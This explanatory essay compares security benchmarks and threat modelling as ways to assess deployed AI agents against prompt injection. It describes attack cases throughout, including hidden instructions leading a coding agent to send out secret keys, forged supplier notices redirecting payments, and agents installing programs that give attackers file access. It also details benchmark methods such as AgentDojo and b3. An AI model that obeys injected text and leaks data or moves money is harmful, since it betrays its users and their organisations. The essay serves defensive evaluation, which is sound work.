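# Benchmarks or threat modelling: how to assess the security of deployed AI agents

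## Two ways to judge whether an AI agent is secure

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps to reach a goal, using tools, data and often a memory. Companies use agents to answer email, write and run code, search internal documents and move money. Much of the text an agent reads comes from outsiders, who can word it so that the model follows it as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the hostile text is in content the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

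There are two main ways to judge whether an agent is secure enough to use. A security benchmark runs the agent through a standard set of tasks and attacks and produces a numerical score. In threat modelling, analysts follow a documented procedure to work out what an attacker could reach in one particular system and assign controls to each threat. The resulting threat model describes what the system must protect, who might attack it, what they can do, and which routes lead to harm.

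In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the US standards institute NIST, published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for ways to measure and improve the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that worry about these threats holds back adoption, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

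### Why an agent differs from ordinary software

The invoice agent is an invented example. It reads a company's incoming email, looks up invoices in a database and can pay suppliers. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send the agent text. An attacker might send a fake notice of new bank details from a supplier, hoping the agent will pay a real invoice into the wrong account.

ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) repeats NIST's point that agents share flaws in authentication and memory management with other software. Prompt injection also resembles an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. But developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets the text as an instruction.

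*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent to the cure for SQL injection. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from all of it. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text can make the model less likely to obey the stranger, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from other text. David C prefers to compare the model with a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owners can only lower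 the risk and limit the damage.

The damage an attacker can do by tricking an agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do. David C advises designers to imagine the attacker controlling the agent's tools directly. Two invoice agents can run on the same model and be equally easy to trick, but if one of them only drafts payments for a clerk to approve, a hostile email may take up a minute of the clerk's time instead of making the company lose the invoice amount.

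*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, takes this further. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and places the security rules outside the model, at the points where the agent accesses files, networks and other protected resources. One of the eleven real attacks it analyses was on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out through a network command. Anthropic required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for this one. If it had, a person could have stopped the attack without any change to the model.

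### What each method would produce

A benchmark of the invoice agent might look like the banking part of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a bank with 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks and 9 attacker goals. One task is to pay a bill stored in a text file; one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases, and after each run a short program inspects the state of the bank. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of the 144 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Suppose the invoice agent completed 14 of the 16 tasks without an attack and achieved the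 attacker's goal in 9 of the 144 attacked cases. It would score 87.5% for benign utility and 6.25% for ASR. Its developers could then change the model or add a filter, run the same cases again and compare the scores.

A threat model of the same agent is a document. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes threat modelling as a structured way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks, and advises teams to start with the assets. Here the assets are the company's money, the suppliers' bank details and the contents of the invoice database. The attacker is anyone who can send an email. The analysts would mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or authority passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. One is where email enters the model's input, and another is where the model's output becomes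 a payment order. The analysts would then trace how an attack could cause harm. A forged notice could redirect a real payment, a false invoice could record a debt that the company does not owe, and the reference line of a payment could carry database contents to an outsider. As defences, they might prescribe payments only to accounts in a supplier register that the agent cannot edit, a clerk's approval above a set sum, and a fixed format for reference lines. They would also record the residual risk, such as an attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox and bills for goods that never arrived. The document need not include an estimate of how often the model would obey a hostile email.

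### Two meanings of "formal"

Threat modelling is formal in the same sense as a financial audit, in that analysts follow written steps and keep a record that others can check. Two competent teams may still reach different findings. A formal proof, by contrast, demonstrates mathematically that a modelled system has a stated property under stated assumptions. For the invoice agent, a proof might show that no output of the language model can cause a payment to an account outside the supplier register, assuming that every payment passes through one gateway and that the gateway works correctly.

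*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that whoever generates an agent's security policy should also use formal methods, in this mathematical sense, to verify that the policy enforces the intended limits. It adds that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy expresses what the users wanted. For example, an agent proven to pay only accounts in the supplier register can still pay a fraudster whose account is already there.

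### Four standards for the evidence

Validity is how far a result shows what people take it to show about the security of the real system. If a tester puts the hostile email in a folder that the invoice agent never opens, the test runs without error and the attack success rate is zero, but the tester learns nothing about the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a scenario that executes properly from one that measures something, and proposes automatic checks for the difference. The number of runs can also mislead. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out that when a tester has switched off a model's random variation, sending the identical request again only replays the earlier result. A hundred such runs are therefore no better than one. The measured outcome must also fit the claim. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model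 Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that unsafe text from a chatbot is not equivalent to an unauthorised email from an agent, and that a harmless-looking answer can conceal a changed database query.

Comparability is whether an assessment's results can be used to compare two systems, or one system at two dates. A shared test helps, but a ranking of models would be a poor guide for a buyer if it reversed when the attacker moved from emails to database records. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) evaluates 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four suites to see whether conclusions about their relative security hold when conditions change. Threat models are harder to compare because each describes one system in its analysts' own terms.

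Coverage is the share of relevant threats that a method examines, and a large number of attack samples does not guarantee it. LLMail-Inject, collected from a public attack contest, contains 208,095 distinct attack samples, all aimed at an email assistant. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies the attacks in existing benchmarks, concludes that testing a defence on one benchmark does not necessarily establish coverage of the wider range of attacks. StepJack, a more specialised benchmark in that survey, splits an attack across several pieces of content that take effect only when the agent processes them together. For example, an invoice agent could read one half of such an attack in an email and the other half in a database record.

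Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a security claim, based on evidence and reasoning that others can inspect. For example, a finance director deciding whether to let the invoice agent pay suppliers unattended needs assurance that an outsider cannot redirect the payments. A good benchmark score or a thorough threat model contributes to that assurance only to the extent that someone can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

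### The case for standard numbers

Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) clearly call for benchmarks in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, a July 2025 paper about systems in which several agents work together. They object that earlier work on agent protocols, the shared rules by which agents exchange tasks and messages, had uncovered weaknesses only "qualitatively". Their example is a threat-modelling study of Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). The study identified possible flaws in message validation, identity and protocol negotiation but did not measure them.

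The proposed benchmark would use realistic scenarios on real protocols, test both single and connected agents, define its metrics and repeat its runs. One metric is the compromise rate, the share of agents in a scenario that end up compromised. An equation for how an attack spreads gives the measurements a common basis. A composite score would start at 100 and lose points for compromised agents, severe harm and slow detection, each with its own weight. The goal is a leaderboard on which one system might score 85 and another 60. When the proposal was written, the benchmark had not been built and the weights had not been set.

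An engineer can't determine from a list of possible flaws which of two protocols is more dangerous, or whether a filter is worth the usefulness it removes, but can try to measure both. Using 2024 models, Debenedetti and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and that a separate attack detector reduced the rate to 8%. It would have been difficult to quantify that improvement through a design review. Sharma and colleagues also expect public scores to encourage developers to do better, as shared tests did in other fields. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Google has asked NIST for agent-specific benchmarks.

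### The case for analysing the deployment

Advocates of threat modelling reply that agents fail because of how people combine their parts, which a general score does not measure. Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), from a security company that sells a threat-modelling product, argues this with a constructed example. A support agent is allowed to read the logs of failed software builds and post comments on a public page. Both tools work as designed, the credentials are valid, and a code scanner finds no bug. An outsider hides a request in the description of a proposed code change, and the agent copies four secret keys from the logs to the public page. The fault lies in the combination of private data, a public channel and a stranger's text, and an analyst could find it by diagramming the data flow, without running an attack. In Snyk's second example, which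 has no attacker, one agent queries a customer database and another posts to a chat channel. An innocent request for a report leads them to expose customers' names and account balances publicly.

Microsoft likewise reports, without giving figures, that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), which promotes a scanning tool, describes an agent with four medium-severity findings. Each looked minor on its own, but together they showed that nothing checked the data anywhere between the user and the database.

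Many benchmarks do not test the assembled system. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), for example, scores the vulnerability of the language model inside an agent. According to the community guide *Benchmarks*, scores of this kind miss credential boundaries, approvals and downstream actions. For the invoice agent, such a score would miss the clerk's approval and, very likely, the supplier register.

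A low attack success rate may also reassure people more than it should. When a defence works 99% of the time, Snyk calls the remaining 1% a standing probability of an incident. If each hostile email independently succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and email costs almost nothing to send. For the same reason, Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to shape the response. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds that no bounded set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour under new inputs and combinations of parts. It makes the same point about static analysis, so analysts who study a design on paper cannot claim completeness either.

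### One author in both camps

The two positions share at least one prominent author, Ken Huang. In February 2025 he introduced MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argued that older methods such as Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories, do not explicitly consider interactions between multiple agents. In April, Huang and Habler (2025) applied MAESTRO to Google's protocol in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*. In July, Huang was the fourth author, after Sharma, Kulkarni and Miles King, of the call for numerical benchmarks. The proposed benchmark builds on MAESTRO, and Huang also co-wrote the A2A study whose findings the July paper describes as qualitative. By February 2026, Leath and Huang were warning that threat models go out of date as developers add tools and edit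 prompts, and recommending an automatic scan of every proposed code change.

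## Arguments about whether security can be measured

Security researchers were arguing about measurement long before AI agents based on language models were deployed. MetriCon 1.0, a 2006 workshop on security metrics, opened with a debate on whether metrics are too hard. According to the account USENIX published, Andrew Jaquith complained that digital security, unlike other fields, had no established techniques of management and control. He wanted metrics that people could gather cheaply and consistently, expressed as numbers with units and specific to their context. He conceded that measurement without a model of how and why things happen would not be enough in the end, but he urged his colleagues to start measuring something.

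An agent's attack success rate easily meets most of Jaquith's conditions. The condition about context is harder to meet, because a rate measured in a simulated bank is specific to that simulation.

### Bellovin on brittle software

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, took the other side. He wanted ratings for software like the load limit of a bridge or the time a safe can resist a burglar with certain tools, but reluctantly concluded that they were out of reach. Any program, including a security program, may contain a bug, and a single attack on that bug can defeat the whole defence.

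Extra layers of defence help less than one might expect, because an attacker can often obtain a copy of the system and work on each layer in private. If the first layer takes two days to defeat and the next takes three, the attacker needs five days. Bellovin wanted layers whose difficulties multiply, but knew of no way to build them in software. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries. Software layers resemble the clicking dials because an attacker can defeat them one at a time.

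The same problem affects the invoice agent. If the company screens email with a filter that anyone can buy, an attacker can rewrite a fake notice on their own copy until the filter accepts it, and then concentrate on the model. It is harder to practise against a clerk who approves payments, but how reliably the clerk catches fraud is also harder to measure.

### Numbers that nobody had validated

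Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveys work on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008 and classifies it by what each method quantified, what it assumed and how its inventors had validated it. For most methods, Verendel found it unclear whether the results were valid for systems in operation. Many assumptions came from other fields, with little evidence that they suited security. He calls the hypothesis that security can be quantified "weak" because researchers had not compared the methods with enough real data, not because the data refute it.

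Researchers trying to measure security borrowed from reliability theory, among other fields. Engineers record when a machine breaks down and use the record to predict the next failure. This works for worn bearings, whose failures don't depend on what the engineers have recorded. In the talk *Software Quality in a Business Context*, which gives nine reasons why security is hard to measure, Pfleeger (2009) points out that an adversary invents new strategies and so changes the environment in which the system runs.

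Another of Pfleeger's reasons is that testers cannot test every security requirement. The invoice agent should pay genuine invoices and do nothing else. A tester can check individual payments, but "nothing else" covers an unlimited number of possible actions. Pfleeger links general statements of this kind to the halting problem, where it has been proven that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Testers can only approximate, and she says approximations "build confidence but not assurance".

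She also doubts the value of a single overall score, because priorities differ between systems. Accurate data matters most in a billing system, while in a network that controls a factory, secrecy matters far less than keeping the controls available and correct. The same objection can be raised against the composite score that Sharma and colleagues proposed for multi-agent systems. Two systems could both score 70 because of different failures, only one of which would ruin a particular buyer.

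*Why Measuring Security Is Hard* (Pfleeger and Cunningham, 2010) lists what people want from measurement: more accountability, a way to demonstrate compliance, and knowledge of whether and how much their spending improves security. These goals need different evidence. A company can show that it complied with a testing rule by producing the test report, even if the test reveals little about the next attack.

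### The average attack and the chosen attack

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a fake notice of new bank details, and the invoice agent always obeys one of them and never obeys the others. The average success rate across all wordings is 0.01%. A tester who tries 300 different wordings at random has a 97% chance of missing the one that works, but that wording works every time for an attacker who knows it.

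Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds, and w(a) the share of the test's attempts that use it. The test estimates the average, m, the sum of w(a) × s(a) over all attacks. The attacker is interested in the largest s(a). An average cannot exceed its largest value, so if m is high, at least one attack succeeds at least that often.

A low average success rate is weak evidence that an agent resists every attack. If attack a makes up a share w(a) of the attempts and succeeds at rate s(a), it contributes w(a) × s(a) to the average m, so s(a) cannot be greater than m/w(a). For example, if an attack makes up 1% of the attempts and the average is 0.5%, that attack succeeds at most half the time. If the testers leave an attack out, w(a) is zero and the average places no limit on its success rate.

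### What 300 clean trials show

Even when no attack in a test succeeds, the true success rate for similar attacks may be above zero. Suppose a tester draws 300 attacks at random from a very large collection and the invoice agent resists them all. If the true success rate over the collection is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%.

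For n trials, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is therefore about 1%. This bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same collection.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each of k attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is how the earlier figure of 63% for 100 emails was calculated. An agent with p = 0.2% has a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials, so the clean test gives little reason to rule out this rate. At this rate, 15 hostile emails have a 3.0% chance of producing at least one fraudulent payment, and 1,000 have an 86.5% chance.

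The finance director might accept a 5% chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile emails succeeds. That requires a success rate of about 0.005% per email. To support that figure with the 3/n bound, the tester would need roughly 58,000 trials without a success.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If the agent always responds to a given email in the same way, sending that email 1,000 times amounts to one attempt, with a 0.2% chance of success. Similarly, a tester who sends ten messages 30 times each may learn little more from those 300 trials than from ten, for which the exact bound is 26%.

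One attempt can also change the chances of later ones. A company that blocks a sender after one suspicious email lowers the attacker's remaining chances, while an attacker who learns from failure raises them. If an attacker sends 14 emails with a 0.2% chance each and learns from them how to write a fifteenth that works half the time, the chance of at least one success is about 51%. When each of k attempts has the same overall probability p of success but the dependence between them is unknown, the chance of at least one success can be anywhere from p to kp, capped at 100%. For 15 emails at 0.2%, that range is 0.2% to 3%, which is still useful to know, but for 1,000 emails it is 0.2% to 100%.

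### Herley on what observation can establish

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the difficulty would remain however many trials a tester ran. He explains that protecting something means avoiding bad outcomes in the future. If someone predicts that attackers will break into a system but gives no date, a break-in proves the prediction right, but no period without one can prove it wrong. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that the password is insecure.

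People can therefore observe a system's insecurity but not its security. One payment to a fraudster shows that the invoice agent is insecure, but a year without fraud may mean either that it is secure or that no capable attacker has tried. Pfleeger adds that people tend to assume the system is secure, because the longer they go without an attack, the less likely they think one is.

A security claim becomes testable when it has a deadline. The company can check in January whether "No outsider will redirect a payment before 31 December" was true, but it then learns only about the previous year. A mathematical proof can cover the future if its assumptions about the system and the attacker hold. Böhme (2024) observes in *Guarantees in Security* that provable security has not stopped attackers from finding flaws.

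### Measuring differences and costs

Shostack + Friends' *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010), a reply to Verendel on Adam Shostack's blog, objects that the hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security is too broad. Shostack would also dispute that numbers can correctly represent "health", yet many aspects of health are worth measuring. Just as a doctor can learn from a patient's blood pressure without a unit of health, an engineer can learn from an attack success rate without claiming to have measured the agent's security.

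It is useful to measure how much a defence reduces the rate of successful attacks. Suppose 30 of 300 hostile emails succeed against the invoice agent without a filter, and six succeed with it. The filter has reduced the success rate on these emails from 10% to 2%. If the filter can only discard emails, and nothing else about the agent changes, it cannot make any attack more likely to succeed, so the worst case cannot get worse. The worst case may not improve, however, because the filter might let the attacker's best email through.

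A comparison of two different models lacks this advantage, since each may resist attacks that defeat the other. Even the simple filter can do harm indirectly. Pfleeger warns that people may take more risks when they believe security has improved. For example, a company satisfied with its 2% might stop asking the clerk to approve payments.

Another measurable quantity is the effort an attack takes. Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson of Chalmers University hypothesized that a system is more secure if breaking into it takes more effort. They had no data on real attackers, so they asked students to breach a system. According to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a computer assurance conference, the breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution over time, with an expected value of four hours. If the time to a breach follows that distribution, about 63% of breaches happen within the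 first four hours, and the chance of one in the next hour is the same however long the students have worked.

The four-hour figure applies only to those students and that system, and a professional might need ten minutes. Someone who finds an email that fools the invoice agent can also send copies to every company using the same agent, so the effort per theft falls, whereas a burglar must spend another half hour on each new safe. Effort is still worth measuring. Herley notes that attackers can seldom adapt without effort or expense, and that probabilistic methods become very useful once analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge, abilities and money.

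### When threat modelling escapes the test

Herley's argument also applies to threat modelling, which he names as one source of security goals. Analysts of the invoice agent might set two goals, that it pays only accounts in the supplier register and that a clerk approves every large payment. Anyone can check whether the agent meets these goals. The claim that meeting them is enough to prevent theft can also be refuted, for instance if a fraudster who is already in the register collects small payments.

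Suppose the analysts say that the clerk's approval is necessary for security. To refute them, a critic would have to produce an agent that is secure without a clerk, but nobody can observe that an agent is secure. The claim may be correct, but if it were wrong, no evidence could show it. The mistake would also be easy to make, because every robbery of a system without a clerk seems to support the claim.

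Herley worries that security controls accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a control but no observation can justify removing one. His example is the advice to use a different password for every account. A person with 100 random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, of which 4,000 are the passwords themselves and about 525 are for matching them to accounts. Each rule is sufficient against some attack, but people who treat every rule as necessary end up demanding more than anyone can do.

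Nobody can rank such rules by evidence either. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most. Similarly, if an invoice agent has thirty compulsory controls and a company can afford only ten, the company could have no evidence for choosing which ten.

Even the claim that a control "improves" security is hard to test when attacks are rare. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to observe millions of users for several years to see whether a countermeasure works. In a smaller study, users with and without the countermeasure could fare equally well even if it works, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare the same until a ship sinks.

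Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference. The analysts could claim that when the model obeys a forged notice, an agent with the supplier register will send less money to the wrong account than an agent without it. A tester can create that condition by planting forged notices, and equal losses would count against the register. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he advises managers to describe what evidence would convince them that they were wrong. Not all security researchers have adopted that standard. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in their field.

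### Which objections apply to which method

Neither a clean benchmark result nor a careful threat model shows that an agent is secure, so Herley's main objection applies to both. Pfleeger's point about inventive adversaries also applies to both, since a new kind of attack may be missing from the test set and from the analysts' list. Verendel criticised quantitative methods, but analysts who rate threats "high" or "low" also need to check their ratings against what happens. Bellovin's argument about layers gives analysts reason to doubt that several weak controls add up to a strong one.

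The gap between average and worst case is a problem for benchmarks in particular. An analyst can instead assume, as David C recommends, that some email will take control of the model, and ask what happens next. The number of attempts then matters much less, because a working supplier register blocks a payment to an unknown account on the thousandth attempt as it did on the first.

Controls that nobody can show to be unnecessary accumulate mainly in threat modelling. An attack success rate does not imply that any control is necessary, and testers can check a control by removing it and running the attacks again. If the rate stays the same, they have a reason to question the control, though their tests may have left out the attack it stops.

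## Benchmarks that use a fixed set of attacks

### One AgentDojo run, step by step

In AgentDojo's simulated bank, a run pairs one user task, such as paying the bill in a text file, with one attacker's goal, which the benchmark calls an injection task. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls it requires, so the tester can tell which data the agent will read and where to put the hostile text.

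The agent receives the user's request and a description of its tools. It calls a tool, reads the result, chooses the next call and continues until it considers the job done. In this example, the file it opens contains both the bill and the attacker's instruction.

After the agent finishes, separate programs check whether it completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because hostile text that fools the agent could fool the judge too.

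They score usefulness and attack success separately because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. The attack detector in their tests raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. A simpler defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted data, so an agent asked to summarise emails could not send one. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools that the attacker wants, which was true of 17% of the cases. The invoice agent would be in that group because it needs the payment tool to pay suppliers.

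### The 2024 results and newer models

The 2024 version pairs user tasks with injection tasks in four suites: 240 pairs for office work, 105 for the chat service Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking, or 629 in all. The overall ASR therefore depends on how many tasks the researchers wrote for each suite. Against GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, attacks in the Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time. Attacks in the travel suite that aimed to both make an expensive booking and steal personal data never succeeded.

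Small changes in wording also affected how often attacks succeeded. A hostile message succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed GPT-4o and its user in general terms, 47.7% when it named both correctly, and 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones obeyed the hostile text but failed to complete the theft. A low ASR could therefore reflect a model's inability to carry out the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a partial check for this in AgentDojo, in which the tester gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails even then, its failure to achieve that goal during an attack is little evidence of resistance.

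All of these models are now old, and it is hard to say how current ones perform on AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* has the broadest recent results, covering 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. Hostile text in a tool's output succeeded in 37.5% of cases on average, and in 8.8% for Gemini-3-Flash. But the researchers added a tool that the attacker controls, so these figures cannot be compared with those from 2024. AgentDojo has also grown from 629 cases to more than 900, so a score means little unless the version is reported with it.

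Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 come from a different test, by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model came first.

Single attempts against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases, almost twice the measured figure. The successes must therefore cluster, with some attacks working repeatedly and others hardly ever. Estimating the risk over 15 attempts from the single-attempt rate, as if attempts were independent, would have overstated it here.

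### b3 and the threat snapshot

*Breaking Agent Backbones* introduced the b3 benchmark in 2025. Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, produced the paper with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute and two universities. b3 tests the agent at a single moment in a task, whereas AgentDojo simulates the whole task.

This is possible because a language model keeps no state between calls. At every step, the surrounding software sends it the complete context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and any retrieved documents. A tester can therefore recreate the moment of attack by supplying the same context, without running the steps that led to it.

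A threat snapshot describes the agent and its state, and contains the full context before the attack. It also states the attacker's objective and route, and includes one function that inserts the attack text and another that scores the model's output from 0 to 1. In one snapshot, a legal assistant has just retrieved court documents for a lawyer, and one document contains text meant to make the assistant email protected witness information to an outsider. The tester calls the model once and compares the email it proposes with the one the attacker wanted.

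The snapshots come from a threat analysis in which the researchers listed two routes for hostile text (typed directly or placed in something the agent reads) and six kinds of attacker objective, from stealing data to blocking normal work. They then designed ten applications that cover both routes and all six objectives. Each snapshot is in effect a small threat model with a scoring rule. The researchers also recommend using snapshots for threat modelling, with analysts building one for every combination of route and objective that is possible in their own agent. By their count, AgentDojo covers only three of the six objectives, but these are the researchers' own categories.

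Lakera collected attacks through a game in which 947 people tried to defeat the ten applications. Each player faced one of seven models and saw a score after every attempt. The players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) passed the threshold for success. The researchers sent the successful attacks to all seven models and ranked the attacks by average score.

Each application has three levels of defence: a basic set of instructions, a stricter set, and the basic set with the same model also used as a judge. The benchmark keeps the seven best attacks for each level of each application, 210 in total. These are much stronger than the attacks that Lakera released publicly, with an average score of 0.56 compared with 0.18.

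Each model under test then faces all 21 attacks on an application at each of the three levels, five times over, which makes 3,150 scores. If s is one score, the vulnerability score V is

V = (1/30) Σ over snapshots (1/21) Σ over attacks (1/5) Σ over repeats of s.

Many scores give partial credit, so a V of 0.30 does not mean that 30% of attacks succeeded. For example, when the attacker wants the developer's secret instructions, a model that reveals half the words in order scores 0.44. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the five repeats, so they account for the model's randomness but not for the chance that other players would have found other attacks.

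### What b3 found in 34 models

Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked as the most secure model. Models were usually less vulnerable when they reasoned at length before answering, except for the smallest ones. Size alone made no consistent difference. Newer and more capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th.

Models available only through their developer's service generally scored better than models with downloadable weights. The comparison is uneven because such a service may include filters that the downloadable models lacked. The rankings also changed with the kind of attack, so the model with the best overall score may not be the best choice for an agent that mostly reads documents.

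To test whether a different set of tests would give the same ranking, the researchers invented ten new applications and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they adapted those attacks back to the original applications, the correlation was only 0.57. They concluded that the quality of the attacks matters more than the choice of scenarios. This means that someone who runs b3 with the weaker public attacks may get a different ranking from the published one.

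### What is lost by testing the model alone

b3 can estimate how a model reacts to a poisoned document, but not how often the agent would retrieve that document in the first place. It also omits whatever happens after the model answers, so the invoice agent's model would get the same b3 score with or without the supplier register.

Usefulness is missing too, so a model that refused every request involving a document would look excellent on many of the snapshots.

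For attacks that need several steps, the researchers propose one snapshot per step and take the lowest vulnerability score in the chain as a lower bound on the risk of the whole attack. That score seems to be an upper bound instead. Suppose the scores are probabilities. If a hostile web page corrupts a research agent's report 50% of the time, and a corrupted report leads a trading agent to place an order 40% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 20% of the time. A chain can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so 40% is an upper bound for that chain. The attacker may have other chains, but the snapshots for this one cannot measure them.

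### Why an attack failed

When an attack fails, even a test of the whole agent doesn't show whether the model refused or whether it obeyed and the surrounding software blocked the action. The company depends on the model's judgment in the first case and on the block in the second. If it depends on the model's judgment, it should retest after every model update.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separated the two by placing a recorder between the agent software and the model. The study combined three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five Chinese models and attacked each pair 20 times in each of three ways. In every attack, another agent sent a task meant to make the target install a program that would give the attacker access to files. The 900 runs ended as follows.

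| Outcome | What stopped the attack | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did none of the harmful task | The model | 50% |
| The agent began it and then stopped by itself | The model | 14% |
| The model went through with it, but a control blocked it | The agent software | 9% |
| The attacker obtained the files | Nothing | 27% |

An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) covers only the last row. When OpenClaw ran the model Kimi K2.7 Code, one attack fooled the model in all 20 runs but never succeeded, because OpenClaw blocked the harmful step each time. The same attack succeeded in all 20 runs when Claude Code ran the same model.

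Han traced part of the difference between the programs to a label in Hermes that warns the model when a message from another agent comes from an untrusted source. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, one attack failed in all 20 runs with the warning, but succeeded in 12 of 20 after Han replaced the warning with neutral wording. The 95% interval for the second success rate is about 39% to 78%, well above zero. Han picked this pairing because it showed the largest contrast between programs, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

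Han tuned the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, so the percentages in the table are not estimates of real-world risk. An AI judge classified each run twice. The two classifications matched in about 90% of runs, and people classified the rest. The first category is based on what the agent did, so it includes runs in which the model ignored the harmful part but may not have recognised it as an attack.

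### Scores that belong to a configuration

If one label can move the success rate from 0% to 60%, a score measures the model together with its instructions and software. A test by 1Password, a password-manager company, also suggests this. In February 2026 the company ran eight models through the 30 scenarios of its SCAM benchmark, and they scored between 35% and 92%. Adding a short file of security instructions raised the scores substantially without any change to the models.

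1Password has a commercial interest in how companies protect the passwords agents use. It also designed both the test and the file, so the file may suit those 30 scenarios better than others. But even a gain limited to those scenarios would show that buyers cannot treat the score as a fixed property of the model.

Where the attacker places the hostile text matters as much. *The Surface You Test* compared the same text in a tool's output and in the tool description given to the model. The attack success rate rose from 8.8% in the output to 74.6% in the description for Gemini-3-Flash, but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. Between the two placements, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) changed order in the ranking by success rate. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking for tool outputs was almost useless for predicting the ranking for tool descriptions.

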